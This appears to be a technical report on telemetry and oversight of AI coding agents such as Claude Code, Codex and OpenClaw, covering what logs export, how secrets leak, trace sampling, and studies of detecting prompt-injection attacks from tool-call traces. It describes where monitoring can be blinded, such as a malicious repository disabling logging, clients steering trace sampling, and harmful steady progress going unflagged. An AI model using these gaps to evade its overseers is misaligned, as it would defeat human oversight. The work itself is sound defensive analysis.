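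Claude Code treats names that users choose as possible content. It replaces the name of a tool on a user-configured MCP server with `mcp_tool`, a custom agent's name with `custom`, and an unofficial plugin's name with `third-party`. Names that Anthropic wrote are left unchanged. An overseer can so count calls to tools on user-configured servers, but cannot tell whether a call went to, for example, a payroll server or a weather server.

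The default record is still detailed and can identify the developer. Durations and sizes are exact, and every event includes the developer's e-mail address if they have signed in with a Claude account. One default metric measures active time, separating the developer's keyboard time from the agent's working time, and an employer could use it to monitor staff. In the desktop app, events also list the working directories, whose names can reveal a client or an unannounced product. By default, Claude Code withholds error messages from failed tools but includes those from failed model requests, so the latter are worth checking for unexpected text.

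### What each switch adds

| Switch | Content it adds |
|---|---|
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | text of the user's prompts, and of the model's replies unless their own switch is set to 0 |
| `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` | text of the model's replies |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | commands, file paths, web addresses and other arguments; tools' error messages; real names of custom tools and agents |
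| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | file text, command output and web results, on trace spans |
| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | complete model requests and responses, including the conversation so far |

The prompt switch is easy to misread because it also turns on logging of the model's replies unless the administrator sets the reply switch to 0. If secrets were distributed as in the Soei corpus, an administrator who wanted only the prompts would expose 44 records with credential matches, or 698 if they forgot to set the reply switch. Turning on the tool-details switch would expose the other 628.

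The tool-details switch cuts individual arguments in one field to 512 characters, but that limit is too high to remove the password in the example. A second field contains the full shell command.

The tool-content switch works only with tracing, a beta feature that an administrator must turn on separately. The switch records up to 60 KB per field but omits the output of any call that raises an error, so an overseer who turns it on to study failures may find the spans for those calls empty. Recording edits also requires the tool-details switch.

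For raw model requests, Claude Code offers two of the three choices in the OpenTelemetry specification. It can put the text into log events, cut off at 60 KB by default, or write the full text to files in a local directory and put each file's path in the event. The second option keeps conversation text out of the telemetry store, but the directory accumulates complete copies of the conversation. Claude Code removes the model's extended thinking in both cases, so an overseer can't read that reasoning even in the raw request bodies.

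Anthropic also offers a more detailed tracing mode for debugging, which can add system prompts and model output to the spans, but warns against using it in production.

### Who controls the switches

A coding agent often runs in a repository that a stranger wrote, and the repository can include settings for the agent. If those settings could control telemetry, an attacker could publish a useful-looking project that turned on content capture and sent every prompt to the attacker's collector. Claude Code therefore ignores OpenTelemetry exporter variables in a repository's settings files. Developers can set them in their shell or personal settings, and administrators can set them for the whole company in managed settings.

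A repository can still turn telemetry off by setting the log exporter to `none` in a settings file, unless a source with higher authority, such as managed settings, sets the same variable. This protects the developer's privacy, but a malicious project could use it to stop the logging that overseers rely on before misleading the agent. An administrator who depends on the log has to set both the exporter and the collector's address in a source that the repository can't override.

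Until Claude Code version 2.1.217, a developer could redirect one type of data away from the company's collector by setting a separate address for it. The detailed tracing mode allowed a similar redirection until version 2.1.251. Claude Code now removes the conflicting settings at startup, but this doesn't restrict what the telemetry contains.

### Cowork and Codex

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, has its own telemetry form in the administrators' console. That form does not affect Claude Code, and Claude Code's server-managed settings do not apply to Cowork. Cowork reportedly exports full detail once an administrator configures its telemetry. If so, an administrator who has checked that Claude Code omits prompts and commands cannot assume that Cowork does too, and should inspect a test event before connecting Cowork to a shared store.

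According to OpenAI's configuration guide as of late 2025, Codex exports nothing by default. Once an operator chooses an exporter, the `log_user_prompt` setting controls whether the text of the user's prompts is included. It is off by default, so the prompt event contains only the prompt's length. But the tool-result event includes the call's arguments and a snippet of its output, along with the tool's name, the duration and the outcome, and `log_user_prompt` does not affect these fields.

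A switch that covers only prompts misses most of the places where secrets appear. OpenAI advises operators to treat tool arguments and outputs as sensitive and preferably to redact them at the collector. But by then the text has left the developer's machine, and the operator depends on a scanner to recognise each secret.

### The web-shop repair in both products

The repair takes three tool calls (to read the configuration file, list the migrations and apply the missing one) and four requests to the model. The table shows what the company's telemetry store would hold if export were turned on. The Codex rows are based on OpenAI's late-2025 description of the fields.

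| Product and setting | Developer's request | Configuration file | Command that lists the migrations | Password stored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, default | length | file-reading tool, success, duration, sizes | shell tool, success, duration, sizes | no |
| Claude Code, all content switches on | full text | full text | full command and output | yes |
| Codex, default | length | snippet of the text | full command and snippet of the output | yes |
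| Codex, prompt logging on | full text | snippet of the text | full command and snippet of the output | yes |

Claude Code's default record contains less information about the command than the content-free event in the first example, which named a database client as the program. Claude Code's record shows only that a shell ran, which would be true whether the command listed a directory or deleted the orders. But it gives the exact sizes of the command and its result, while the earlier event gave only ranges.

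With every telemetry option on, Claude Code stores several copies of the password. The tool-details switch alone records the shell command once in the decision event and twice in the result event. The raw bodies add more copies because the second, third and fourth requests to the model contain the text of the configuration file. Deleting the password from this store would require finding it in log events, trace spans and request bodies, which all use different field names.

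Codex records the password under either setting, because the agent runs `psql` through the shell tool, and the tool's recorded arguments include the command with the password in it. The snippet of the configuration file would probably contain the password too, unless the file is long and the database address comes late. The more detailed setting adds only the developer's request to repair the shop, which is the least sensitive text in the run. An operator would be wrong to read "prompts redacted" as a promise about the whole record.

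### Trace context and baggage

Telemetry also adds information to the requests that an agent sends to other systems, which can leak data even if the store contains no content.

For a trace to continue from one program to another, the first must send the second trace context, a short header that contains a trace identifier and a span identifier, both arbitrary numbers. With tracing on, Claude Code sends this header to Anthropic's API with each model request and to MCP servers that it reaches over the web. It also passes the same information to shell commands, so that a script can attach its own spans to the right place in the trace. By default, it does all this only when it connects to Anthropic's API directly rather than through a custom proxy.

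Trace context contains no secrets, but it lets outsiders link events. If an agent calls a calendar server and a travel server while working on one request, both receive the same trace identifier, and their operators could compare logs and learn that the calls came from the same request.

Baggage, another OpenTelemetry feature, is riskier. It is a list of names and values that a program attaches to its outgoing requests for later services to use. Suppose the web shop's support portal starts an agent and puts the customer's e-mail address in the baggage so that internal services can label their spans with it. If the runtime's web library forwards baggage automatically, the address also goes to every outside server the agent calls. OpenTelemetry's documentation warns that baggage can reach third parties this way. A switch that keeps content off spans would not prevent this, because the address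 travels in the request. The operator has to strip baggage at the company's boundary or allow only a short list of names through. Anthropic documents trace context for Claude Code but describes no use of baggage.

Many telemetry collectors require an access token, which must also be kept secret. Claude Code does not pass its OpenTelemetry variables to the commands it runs, so an agent that prints its environment while debugging doesn't copy the token from those variables into the conversation. In cloud sessions, anyone who uses an environment can read its variables, so Anthropic tells administrators to put the token in server-managed settings instead.

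### What a security team can learn from the default

Security teams object that they can learn almost nothing from a prompt's length. "List the orders table" and "Drop the orders table" both have 21 characters. A sudden run of very long prompts might mean that someone is pasting either documents or error logs into the agent.

People usually reply that the useful evidence is in the tool events. Claude Code's default record shows a team that the agent in the example read a file, that the developer approved a shell command at a prompt, and that the command ran successfully. The team can also look for sessions that run with permission checks bypassed, a series of rejected calls followed by an accepted one, or a web request directly after a large file read. The decision events also record permissions, which many full-text logs lack.

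This reply works for questions about permissions and patterns of tool use, but not for questions that depend on the command. A decision event shows that someone rejected a shell command, but not which one. The decision's source can also be vague, because Claude Code reports `config` for any call it decides without asking the user. Anthropic lists eight possible origins for that value, from company policy to a permission the user granted earlier in the session. Anthropic's example for sending events to a security monitoring system turns on full tool detail, with the warning that this detail can be as sensitive as the session itself and that the collector should be approved to hold it.

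A related complaint, that existing telemetry is too coarse, appears in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it or the IETF takes it further. The IETF has not adopted this one as a standard, so it is evidence of the complaint but not of professional agreement on a remedy.

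Telemetry can be more detailed without including free text. When Claude Code's automatic permission classifier blocks a call, it can report the built-in rule behind the decision, such as `data_exfiltration`. When a model refuses a request, the API can assign the refusal to one of four categories. Both fields take their values from short fixed lists, so they can't contain a password, but Claude Code exports them only with the tool-details switch, which also exports every command. A team that wants to count blocked attempts at data theft therefore has to collect any passwords in those commands too.

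For a few versions, Claude Code had an event that came close to separating the two. Its `safety_event` recorded which check had stopped or approved a call, the class of tool, the permission mode, and the number of network connections the sandbox had refused, capped at 20. One of its values, `dangerousRemoval`, marked a built-in check that would clearly interest the owner of an orders table. The event's own fields contained no commands, file paths or host names, although the standard fields attached to every event could still include directory names. Claude Code stopped sending the event with version 2.1.312. Anthropic now refers teams to the decision events, which do not always show which check refused a call.

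## OpenClaw's exporter and its limits on what each field may hold

OpenClaw's telemetry exporter restricts the values of many fields that OpenTelemetry's conventions leave open. OpenClaw is an open-source agent runtime that people use as a personal assistant through chat services such as Telegram, WhatsApp and Slack. A long-running program, the Gateway, passes each message to an agent, runs the model and executes the tool calls. It can also hand a whole turn to another agent, such as Claude Code. The assistant reads private messages and needs credentials for its owner's accounts, so its telemetry could leak both.

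The exporter is a plugin that the operator has to install and enable. The Gateway produces diagnostic events internally, and the plugin converts them into OpenTelemetry metrics, spans and logs. OpenClaw's *Exported spans and diagnostic events* gives an example of an internal event about model use. It contains the provider, the model, token counts, an estimated cost, a duration, a session identifier and the session key `agent:main:main`. The exported metrics and spans omit both session fields. An operator who needs usage figures for each session can query the Gateway, which requires a login and the right permission.

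If OpenClaw had repaired the invented web shop, its default record of the command that lists the migrations would include the tool's name, the duration, the outcome, the exit code and the command's length (96 characters). It would not include the command itself or the working directory. For each model call, OpenClaw records the provider, the model, any error category, the bytes sent and received, and the number of characters in each part of the prompt. It records the provider's request identifier only as a hash.

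### Who chooses the value

Whether a field can hold a secret depends mainly on who chooses its value. OpenClaw's programmers define the possible outcomes of a tool call in advance, and the Gateway measures durations and sizes itself. Nobody else can put text into these fields, so they are safe by design. Tool names, skill names and error messages are usually harmless, but they have to be checked because they come from users, plugin authors and outside services.

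| Group | Fields | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safe by construction | outcomes, error categories, session states, exit codes, durations, counts of tokens, bytes and calls | inferences from exact values |
| Safe only with care | names of tools, skills, agents and plugins; file paths; domains; error text; free-text reasons; hashed identifiers | a value that its author never meant for the store |
| Content | prompts, replies, tool inputs and outputs, tool definitions, log messages | any secret the agent has seen |

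Paths and domains need care because a folder can be named after a client, and a clinic's domain can reveal an illness. OpenClaw's exporter does not record the files or websites that an agent opens. OpenClaw has a second exporter for Prometheus, a monitoring system that collects metrics. OpenClaw's *Prometheus metrics* lists host names, file paths and secret values among the things that never appear in that exporter's output.

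The OpenTelemetry exporter is less strict about host names. According to OpenClaw's *OpenTelemetry configuration*, the exporter by default runs detectors that describe the environment, the process and the host. Such detectors typically record the machine's name and the command that started the program. If an operator starts the Gateway with an access token on the command line, the token could reach the collector even though no listed span or metric field is meant to hold it. Operators can turn the detectors off with one setting.

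### Skill names

A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. OpenClaw has exported skill names by default since *2026.5.24 beta.1* (2026), which added metrics for skill use. Claude Code, by contrast, withholds names that users choose until an administrator turns on its tool-details switch.

Both defaults have drawbacks. If a popular skill turns out to steal data, an OpenClaw operator can use the telemetry to find which agents used it, but a Claude Code administrator with the default settings may not be able to. OpenClaw's default, however, lets everyone with access to the store see the name of a private skill such as `divorce-paperwork`, which reveals something about its owner. OpenClaw also exports each skill's source, so an operator could have the collector keep the names of published skills and replace the rest.

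### How many combinations a metric can have

Prometheus stores a separate time series for each combination of a metric's labels, as it calls attributes. OpenClaw labels its count of tool calls with the tool, the error category, the tool's source and the outcome, among other things. Suppose an installation has 34 tools, 5 error categories, 4 sources (OpenClaw itself, plugins, MCP servers and chat channels) and 3 outcomes. These labels allow at most

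34 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 2,040 series

The actual number would be much lower. If each tool has one source, and one of the five error categories is "none", for calls without an error, then each tool has six combinations: one for success, one for a blocked call and four for errors. For 34 tools, that makes 34 × 6 = 204.

Adding a session identifier would remove the limit, because the maximum would become 2,040 times the number of sessions, which grows for as long as people use the assistant. Even if each session produced only ten combinations, the total would pass 2,040 in the 205th session.

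That is just over the limit of OpenClaw's Prometheus exporter, which keeps at most 2,048 series across all its metrics. It drops any new series beyond that and adds one to a counter of dropped series. Unlike OpenTelemetry, it has no overflow entry, so even the totals would be too low.

Once the limit is reached, the exporter keeps updating existing series but may not record a new kind of error that appears later. OpenClaw advises operators to treat a rising number of dropped series as a sign that some field has too many values, and to fix that field. The limit applies to each Gateway separately, so it doesn't cap the total number of series in the central store. OpenTelemetry warns that the same is true of its own limit.

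OpenClaw reduces the number of series it needs by splitting some metrics. Other programs send the Gateway requests that name a method. One counter records these requests by method, and another records their outcomes by phase, without the method. With 100 methods and ten combinations of phase and outcome, the two counters need 110 series, whereas a combined counter could need 1,000. An overseer can see from these counters that errors have increased, but has to look in the spans to find which method caused them.

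### Fixed lists and the value "unknown"

In the request metrics, the method field takes its values from a fixed list. According to OpenClaw's *Model calls and exported metrics*, OpenClaw's own methods appear by name, methods from plugins appear as `other`, and all others appear as `unknown`. A password in a plugin's method name would therefore not appear in the metric.

Most labels in the Prometheus exporter get a weaker check. OpenClaw redacts their values and checks that they contain only permitted characters. If a value fails, OpenClaw replaces it with `unknown`, `other` or `none`. Both exporters also replace values that look like session keys, such as those beginning with `agent:`.

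A character policy restricts a value's form but not its meaning. A policy that permits the model name `gpt-5.4` would probably also permit the password `tulip-9047-harbor`, since both consist of letters, digits and simple punctuation. Only a list of permitted values would reliably keep the password out.

Replacement also removes information that overseers may need. If ten plugins fail and all appear as `other`, overseers can see how many failed but not which ones. A sudden rise in `unknown` is still worth an alert, because a field may have begun to receive values its designers didn't expect.

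### Blocked calls, loops and stalled sessions

OpenClaw counts every tool call that a policy or the sandbox refuses, and records the tool and a reason for the refusal. Claude Code exports the rule that blocked a call only when the switch that also exports commands is on, so OpenClaw is better for an overseer who wants to count refusals without storing commands. But OpenClaw's list of metrics doesn't specify the permitted reasons, so an operator should check that they come from a fixed set.

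A loop detector reports when an agent keeps repeating tool calls. The record contains the tool's name, the detector that fired, a severity level, the action OpenClaw took and the number of repetitions. It can also include a second tool's name, presumably for an agent that alternates between two. The record omits the calls' arguments, so an overseer cannot tell whether the agent checked on a slow build 30 times or tried 30 passwords. The number of repetitions can't contain a secret, but OpenClaw uses it as an attribute of the metric, so each new value starts another time series unless the exporter groups or caps it.

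OpenClaw distinguishes three kinds of slow session. A long-running session is still making progress, or is waiting for a model that has not been silent too long. A stalled session has active work but no recent progress. A stuck session has out-of-date records and no active work, or is idle with requests waiting behind old activity that no longer belongs to any run. Typing indicators don't count as progress, so OpenClaw can still detect a silent model when the chat window shows the assistant "typing".

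Only stuck sessions have their own counter and span. A stuck session is mostly a bookkeeping fault, but a stalled one may involve a hung command or a model that has stopped responding. An overseer who sets an alert only on the stuck counter would miss stalled sessions. OpenClaw also counts its attempts to recover sessions, with their state, so stalled sessions can appear in that count. In the July 2026 version, OpenClaw waited at least five minutes by default before aborting a stalled run.

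These signals are little help in detecting an agent that makes steady progress on something harmful. Replies, tool activity and status updates all count as progress, so an agent that deletes one customer record after another would look healthy.

The telemetry may also be incomplete, because OpenClaw drops some events from its internal queue when they arrive too quickly. It counts the dropped events and tells operators to check that counter before they treat other counts as complete. Unlike a hash chain, such a counter can reveal missing events. But a failed exporter cannot deliver the counter either, so operators also need an alert for when telemetry stops arriving.

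A count can also mean different things for different agents. OpenClaw records each model request by its own agent as a separate span, but records a whole Claude Code turn as one model-call span, which may cover many requests and retries. The web-shop repair took four model requests, so it would produce four spans with OpenClaw's agent and one with Claude Code. A field shows whether a span covers a request or a turn, and an overseer who ignored it here would get the comparison wrong by a factor of four.

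### Secrets in exported logs

Until February 2026, if an operator turned on log export, OpenClaw's exporter sent all of the application's log messages to the collector unfiltered. OpenClaw's *fix(security): redact sensitive data in OTEL log exports (CWE-532)* says this leaked API keys and tokens to outside monitoring services. OpenClaw already had a function for redacting secrets, but the exporter did not use it. The fix applied that function to log messages, text attributes, and error and reason fields. OpenClaw (2026) included the fix in version 2026.2.23.

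The secrets that OpenClaw could log included access tokens for Telegram bots, because Telegram's web addresses for bot requests contain them. If a request failed, the error message could repeat the address, and OpenClaw would log it. MITRE's *OpenClaw* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, identifies versions before 2026.2.15 as affected and warns that anyone with the token could impersonate the bot. If an operator had turned on log export, OpenClaw could also have sent these tokens to the collector.

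One of the developers' redaction tests logs an invented key and checks that the exported message contains the key's first six characters, `sk-123`, and an ellipsis, but not the full key. An operator may be able to tell from those characters which key to replace. Another test puts a GitHub token in the field that gives the reason for a session's change of state. The code accepted any text in that field, although its name suggests a fixed category.

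The function recognises common key formats, bearer tokens, private keys, assignments such as `KEY=value`, and credential fields in JSON. The developers list no pattern that covers the password in the web shop's database address.

By July 2026, OpenClaw had strengthened its protection of log messages. According to OpenClaw's *OpenTelemetry export*, log export is off by default, and turning it on doesn't export the message text. Each record keeps the severity, the part of the program that produced it, the location in the source code, the trace context and redacted attributes. The February code could put chat and message identifiers on spans, but the July list of span fields doesn't include them.

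Spans for failed webhooks, the web requests outside services use to notify the Gateway, may be a weak point because they still have a field called `openclaw.error`. In the February code, this field held the redacted text of the error. Since the Telegram tokens leaked through error text, operators should inspect the field before connecting the exporter to a shared store.

In April, GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) announced a similar change to GitHub's agent workflows, which now redact sensitive values in span attributes before export. It gives `token`, `secret`, `key` and `auth` as examples. If the filter goes by field names, it could easily remove harmless data. In OpenClaw's metrics, for instance, `openclaw.token` is the type of language-model token, such as input or output, although an attribute with the same name held a GitHub credential in one of the February tests.

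### Switches for content

Operators can still choose to export content. In July 2026, OpenClaw had separate switches for user messages, model replies, tool inputs, tool outputs, the system prompt and tool definitions. Operators could export log messages only by turning on a general setting, which also exported every type of content except the system prompt.

By September, OpenClaw's *Privacy and trace context* described only one switch. It exports everything the general setting did, and still leaves out system prompts and the model's internal thinking. A single switch is easier to audit, but an operator who wants to export tool outputs to investigate failures now has to export the user's private messages too.

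OpenClaw redacts and shortens content before exporting it. For a turn by Claude Code, the prompt can be up to 128 KiB long, or roughly 20,000 English words.

### Why truncation is not redaction

A separate plugin shows the problem with relying on a length limit. Its documentation, *OpenClaw Observability*, recommends using it with the official exporter to get more detailed traces. The plugin's switches for capturing content are all off by default, but according to *Privacy*, its page on content capture, every tool call's span includes a preview of the tool's input, up to 1 KB, regardless of these settings. The preview is meant for debugging and security work.

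The 96-character command from the web-shop repair would fit into this preview about ten times. Even with content capture turned off, an operator who followed the advice to run both plugins would get the command's length from the official exporter and the whole command, including the password, from the other plugin.

Truncation can stop a scanner from finding a secret later. A common type of GitHub token has 36 characters after `ghp_`, and a scanner's rule may require all 36. If the preview ends three characters too early, the rule doesn't match, but an attacker needs to try at most 62³ = 238,328 endings to recover the token. A runtime should therefore redact the full text before shortening it.

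If the operator turns on full content capture, the separate plugin keeps up to 8,192 characters per field, with some characters counting as two. It does not redact this content before export, so the operator has to redact it at the collector or in the store. Configuration changes take effect only after the Gateway restarts, so an operator who finds a password in the traces and turns capture off may continue to collect passwords until the restart.

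The plugin also uses content in a safer way. It checks file paths, commands and incoming messages while they are still available, and raises an alert if, for example, the agent reads a `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords. An overseer can learn something important about the content from the alert without the plugin storing all of it. However, the alert includes a short preview, which could again contain a secret.

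### What sampling does to oversight

Sampling reduces the number of traces stored without changing what each one contains. OpenClaw's example configuration keeps 20% of traces, but without this setting OpenClaw keeps them all. The sampler decides at the root span, based on the trace's identifier, so it normally keeps or drops a whole run.

At a 20% sampling rate, an overseer has an 80% chance of missing any given bad run. If *n* runs go wrong and the sampler treats each independently, the chance of missing all of them is 0.8*ⁿ*, which is 33% for five runs and 11% for ten. It takes 14 bad runs for the overseer to have at least a 95% chance of seeing one.

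For the same reason, sampling protects secrets poorly. If the traces include content, a password that appears in ten separate runs has an 89% chance of reaching the store. Sampling is therefore likely to lose a rare event the overseer needs and keep a password the agent uses often.

This setting does not affect metrics, so the counters still include blocked calls and loops from runs whose traces are missing. An overseer may learn that the sandbox blocked a call but have no trace to investigate. Clients may also influence which traces OpenClaw keeps, because the Gateway preserves the sampling flag that an authenticated client sends with a request. A test program can use the flag to request that its traces be kept, but another client could presumably use it to request that its traces be dropped. An operator who depends on traces should test what happens in that case.

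A collector can instead wait until a trace is complete before deciding whether to keep it. The operator could keep every trace with an error, a loop or a blocked call, plus 20% of the rest. This requires sending every trace to the collector, and it may still drop a trace in which a harmful command succeeds on the first attempt.

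## How well attacks on agents are detected with and without content

An operator who stores only tool names, sizes and outcomes, as OpenClaw's exporter does by default, needs to know how many attacks would go undetected. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured this by training the same kind of detector twice, once on metadata and once on the text of tool calls. The detector with the text was far better at telling attacked sessions from normal ones, but most attacks in the test data changed little besides the text. Detectors without access to content have done better in other studies, on attacks and failures that change which tools an agent uses.

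### The same detector with metadata and with text

Most of Zavrak's data come from RAS-Eval, a benchmark in which agents use MCP tools for 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. It contains 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. In 7.2% of the attacked sessions, the attacker altered what the agent sent to a tool, for example by replacing a file path. In 11.1%, the attacker falsified the tool's response, and in 81.9%, the attacker did both. A second benchmark, ATBench, has 502 normal and 497 attacked sessions, typically with two or three tool calls each.

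The metadata version of the detector received three facts about each call: the tool's name, the length of the response, and a number below 10,000 that a hash function computed from the arguments. The content version received embeddings of the arguments and the response. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Zavrak used a small, publicly available model that converts up to 512 characters into 384 numbers.

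Both versions represented each session as a graph that linked each call to the next one and to later calls that reused part of its response. GraphSAGE, a neural network for graphs, then scored each session for signs of an attack.

Zavrak's main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three attacked sessions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two normal ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The attacked session scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67.

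On tasks absent from training, GraphSAGE reached 0.640 with metadata and 0.917 with content. Including content mattered more than the choice of detector. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, also reached 0.917 with the embeddings, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.975.

Zavrak concludes that metadata is insufficient whatever the architecture, but reports results for tree-based methods only with content. The metadata scores all come from graph networks, so the strongest method might score above 0.640 without content. The 0.640 score is also unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.106 over three runs, compared with 0.018 with content.

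### Why the test tasks must be new to the detector

Researchers often split a dataset's sessions at random into training and test sets. In RAS-Eval, this puts sessions of the same task in both sets. Each task uses its own few tools, so a detector can learn that certain combinations of tools usually come from attacked sessions, then recognise those combinations in the test set. Such a detector has learned which tasks the benchmark's makers attacked most often, which does not help it detect new attacks.

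Zavrak therefore assigned whole tasks to one side or the other, with 70% of tasks for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for the test. The table compares the two methods for GAT, another graph network. (Zavrak attributes the metadata score of 0.640 to GAT in one table and to GraphSAGE in another.)

| Features | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, random split |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 |

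An operator who used a random split would have concluded that metadata is nearly as good as text. If a company's agents repeat the same tasks every day, a detector can fairly benefit from learning each task's normal routine and looking for departures from it. But the detector here learned which tasks were attacked in one benchmark, and real attackers will choose other tasks.

### Attacks that leave the tools unchanged

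An attacker in RAS-Eval typically swaps an argument or falsifies a response while the agent keeps calling the same tools. A record without text barely shows such a change, so a metadata score near chance is expected for these attacks. That score is little evidence of how well metadata would reveal an attack that makes the agent send an extra e-mail.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested attacks of that second kind. Their main dataset, AgentDrift, contains indirect prompt injections, in which instructions planted in a tool's output redirect the agent towards the attacker's goal. A logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.879 using no text, only the number of calls to each tool and ten features such as session length and the share of calls that write data. Keeping training and test tasks separate lowered the score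 only slightly. The two benchmarks differ too much for a direct comparison with Zavrak's 0.640, but the gap suggests that the value of metadata depends heavily on what the attacker changes.

New tools are a bigger problem. When fewer than about half of the tool calls in the test involved tools seen in training, the ranking of the detectors reversed. No detector trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on a second benchmark, AgentDojo, whether or not it used text. Their scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.52, yet one reached 0.996 when Abbasi and colleagues trained it on AgentDojo. Within each benchmark, the wording of the generated sessions or of the attacks was enough to separate the two classes, so a detector that reads text can also succeed by memorising that wording.

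AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that was not trained on either benchmark, did carry over. It uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, based on tool names and arguments but not results, and reached 0.930 on AgentDojo. This is better evidence for the value of content than Zavrak's result, because the monitor could not have learned the benchmark's wording from training on it.

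Zavrak's content scores may also be too high because every attacked session in RAS-Eval comes from one model, glm-4-flash, while the normal sessions come from eight. A detector could partly be recognising how glm-4-flash writes. Zavrak found that metadata could not identify the model, but the text still might. Testing on glm-4-flash sessions alone would settle this, but RAS-Eval has too few normal ones.

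Zavrak's three metadata features are also unlike what a runtime such as OpenClaw exports. They leave out durations, errors and refused calls, any of which might reveal an attack. But they include a hash of the arguments, and the software has to compare text to draw some of the graph's links. The experiment therefore does not measure how well attacks can be detected from an ordinary content-free record, which could give better or worse results.

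Detectors with access to the text also missed attacks. In one test run, the content version caught 86.9% of sessions in which the attacker had changed both arguments and responses, but only 21 of 57 (36.8%) in which only an argument had been changed. Replacing one file path with another barely changes the embedding. On ATBench, the best content detector reached only 0.784, and Zavrak gives no metadata result for comparison.

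### When one session in a thousand is attacked

AUROC does not depend on how common attacks are, but the workload of the people who review alerts does. At the threshold Zavrak used, GraphSAGE with content had a recall of 0.769 and a false-positive rate, the share of normal sessions that it flagged, of 0.107. If one session in 1,000 is attacked, the share of alerts that are real is

0.001 × 0.769 / (0.001 × 0.769 + 0.999 × 0.107) ≈ 0.007

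or about 0.7%. Out of 100,000 sessions, 100 are attacked and the detector finds 77 of them. It also flags 10,689 normal sessions, so reviewers would open about 139 harmless sessions for each real attack.

The rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, but the problem persists at higher rates. The next table applies the same formula to two of Zavrak's content detectors.

| Share of sessions attacked | Real alerts, GraphSAGE | Real alerts, XGBoost |
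|---|---|---|
| 86.3% (as in RAS-Eval) | 97.8% | 98.8% |
| 2% | 12.8% | 21.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

GraphSAGE flags about one in nine normal sessions. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, it would have to cut that to about one in 1,300, with the same recall, for half of its alerts to be real.

Abbasi and colleagues found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sessions in the evaluations they audited, and that none of the eleven studies varied this share. At a 2% attack rate, their detector without text raised about 12 false alerts for each true one. AlignmentCheck, using an openly available model, did only slightly better, as 9.6% of its alerts were real. Access to content improves the ranking of sessions, but neither of these detectors could safely block an agent automatically. Zavrak's detector also scores a session only after it has ended, which is too late to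 block anything.

### Loops, silent failures and fixed workflows

Zavrak cites an earlier study that used OpenTelemetry traces and achieved "up to 98% detection". That study, *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), trained XGBoost on 16 features of each trace, such as token counts, durations and numbers of steps, although some features also used the prompts. The 98% is the share of traces from a stock-market assistant that the model classified correctly, and none of the anomalies was an attack.

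The task was also easier than the figure suggests. Pathak and colleagues labelled a trace as abnormal if any agent or tool ran more than once, a span had an error, or the agent left the path an expert expected. The numbers of steps and tools were among the most important features, so the classifier could largely relearn the labelling rule. A runtime can count repeated calls without a classifier, as OpenClaw's loop detector does. The classifier missed 13 of the 438 anomalies, and these tended to be short sessions that took a wrong path without repeating anything. Each user prompt also appeared in nine traces, with different models and system prompts, and Pathak and colleagues do not mention keeping these repeats out of the test set.

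Failures without loops or errors are harder to detect. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents that often gave up early and ended with a polite message. The number of steps in a run, a single integer, predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.716, compared with 0.551 for an embedding of the text.

Neither signal was dependable. Transcript length predicted failure well for airline tasks (0.740), but for retail tasks, failed runs were slightly shorter than successful ones. The text signal scored 0.805 in a version of the test where GPT-4o played the customer, but only 0.547 with a different model in that role. An operator would need to calibrate either signal for each kind of task.

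Fixed workflows suit coarse records better. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns the usual order of tool calls from normal sessions and flags any order it has not seen. If the order is familiar, a language model checks whether the tools' inputs and outputs make sense together. In a test with an agent that directs patients to clinic departments, 150 abnormal sessions had an unfamiliar order and 150 had a familiar one. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, the detector caught 141 of the first group and 148 of the second. A check of order alone would have missed the entire second group, which had errors such as sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

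Liu and colleagues also tested the detector on a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities, and it caught 132 of 140 planted anomalies. One attack made the agent write its report before verifying the code, which an overseer could see from tool names and times. Another replaced a web address with a script that opened an outside connection. Detecting this would require the tool call's arguments. The study does not report a false alarm rate for the company's normal sessions. These results may not apply to a coding agent that chooses its own commands, because it has no comparable fixed order.

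More detail can still produce a worse detector. In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) trained a language model on security examples and gave it traces with tool names, times and parameters. It labelled 10 of 15 benign traces as malicious, a false-positive rate of 66.7%, and the other five as suspicious. In one benign trace, the agent had only queried a database, made a PDF and e-mailed the report. Del Rosario estimates that about 90% of the training data concerned attacks, and telling the model that most workflows are harmless changed none of the results. With only 15 benign traces, the true rate could easily be 40% or 85%, but either would be too high for routine use.

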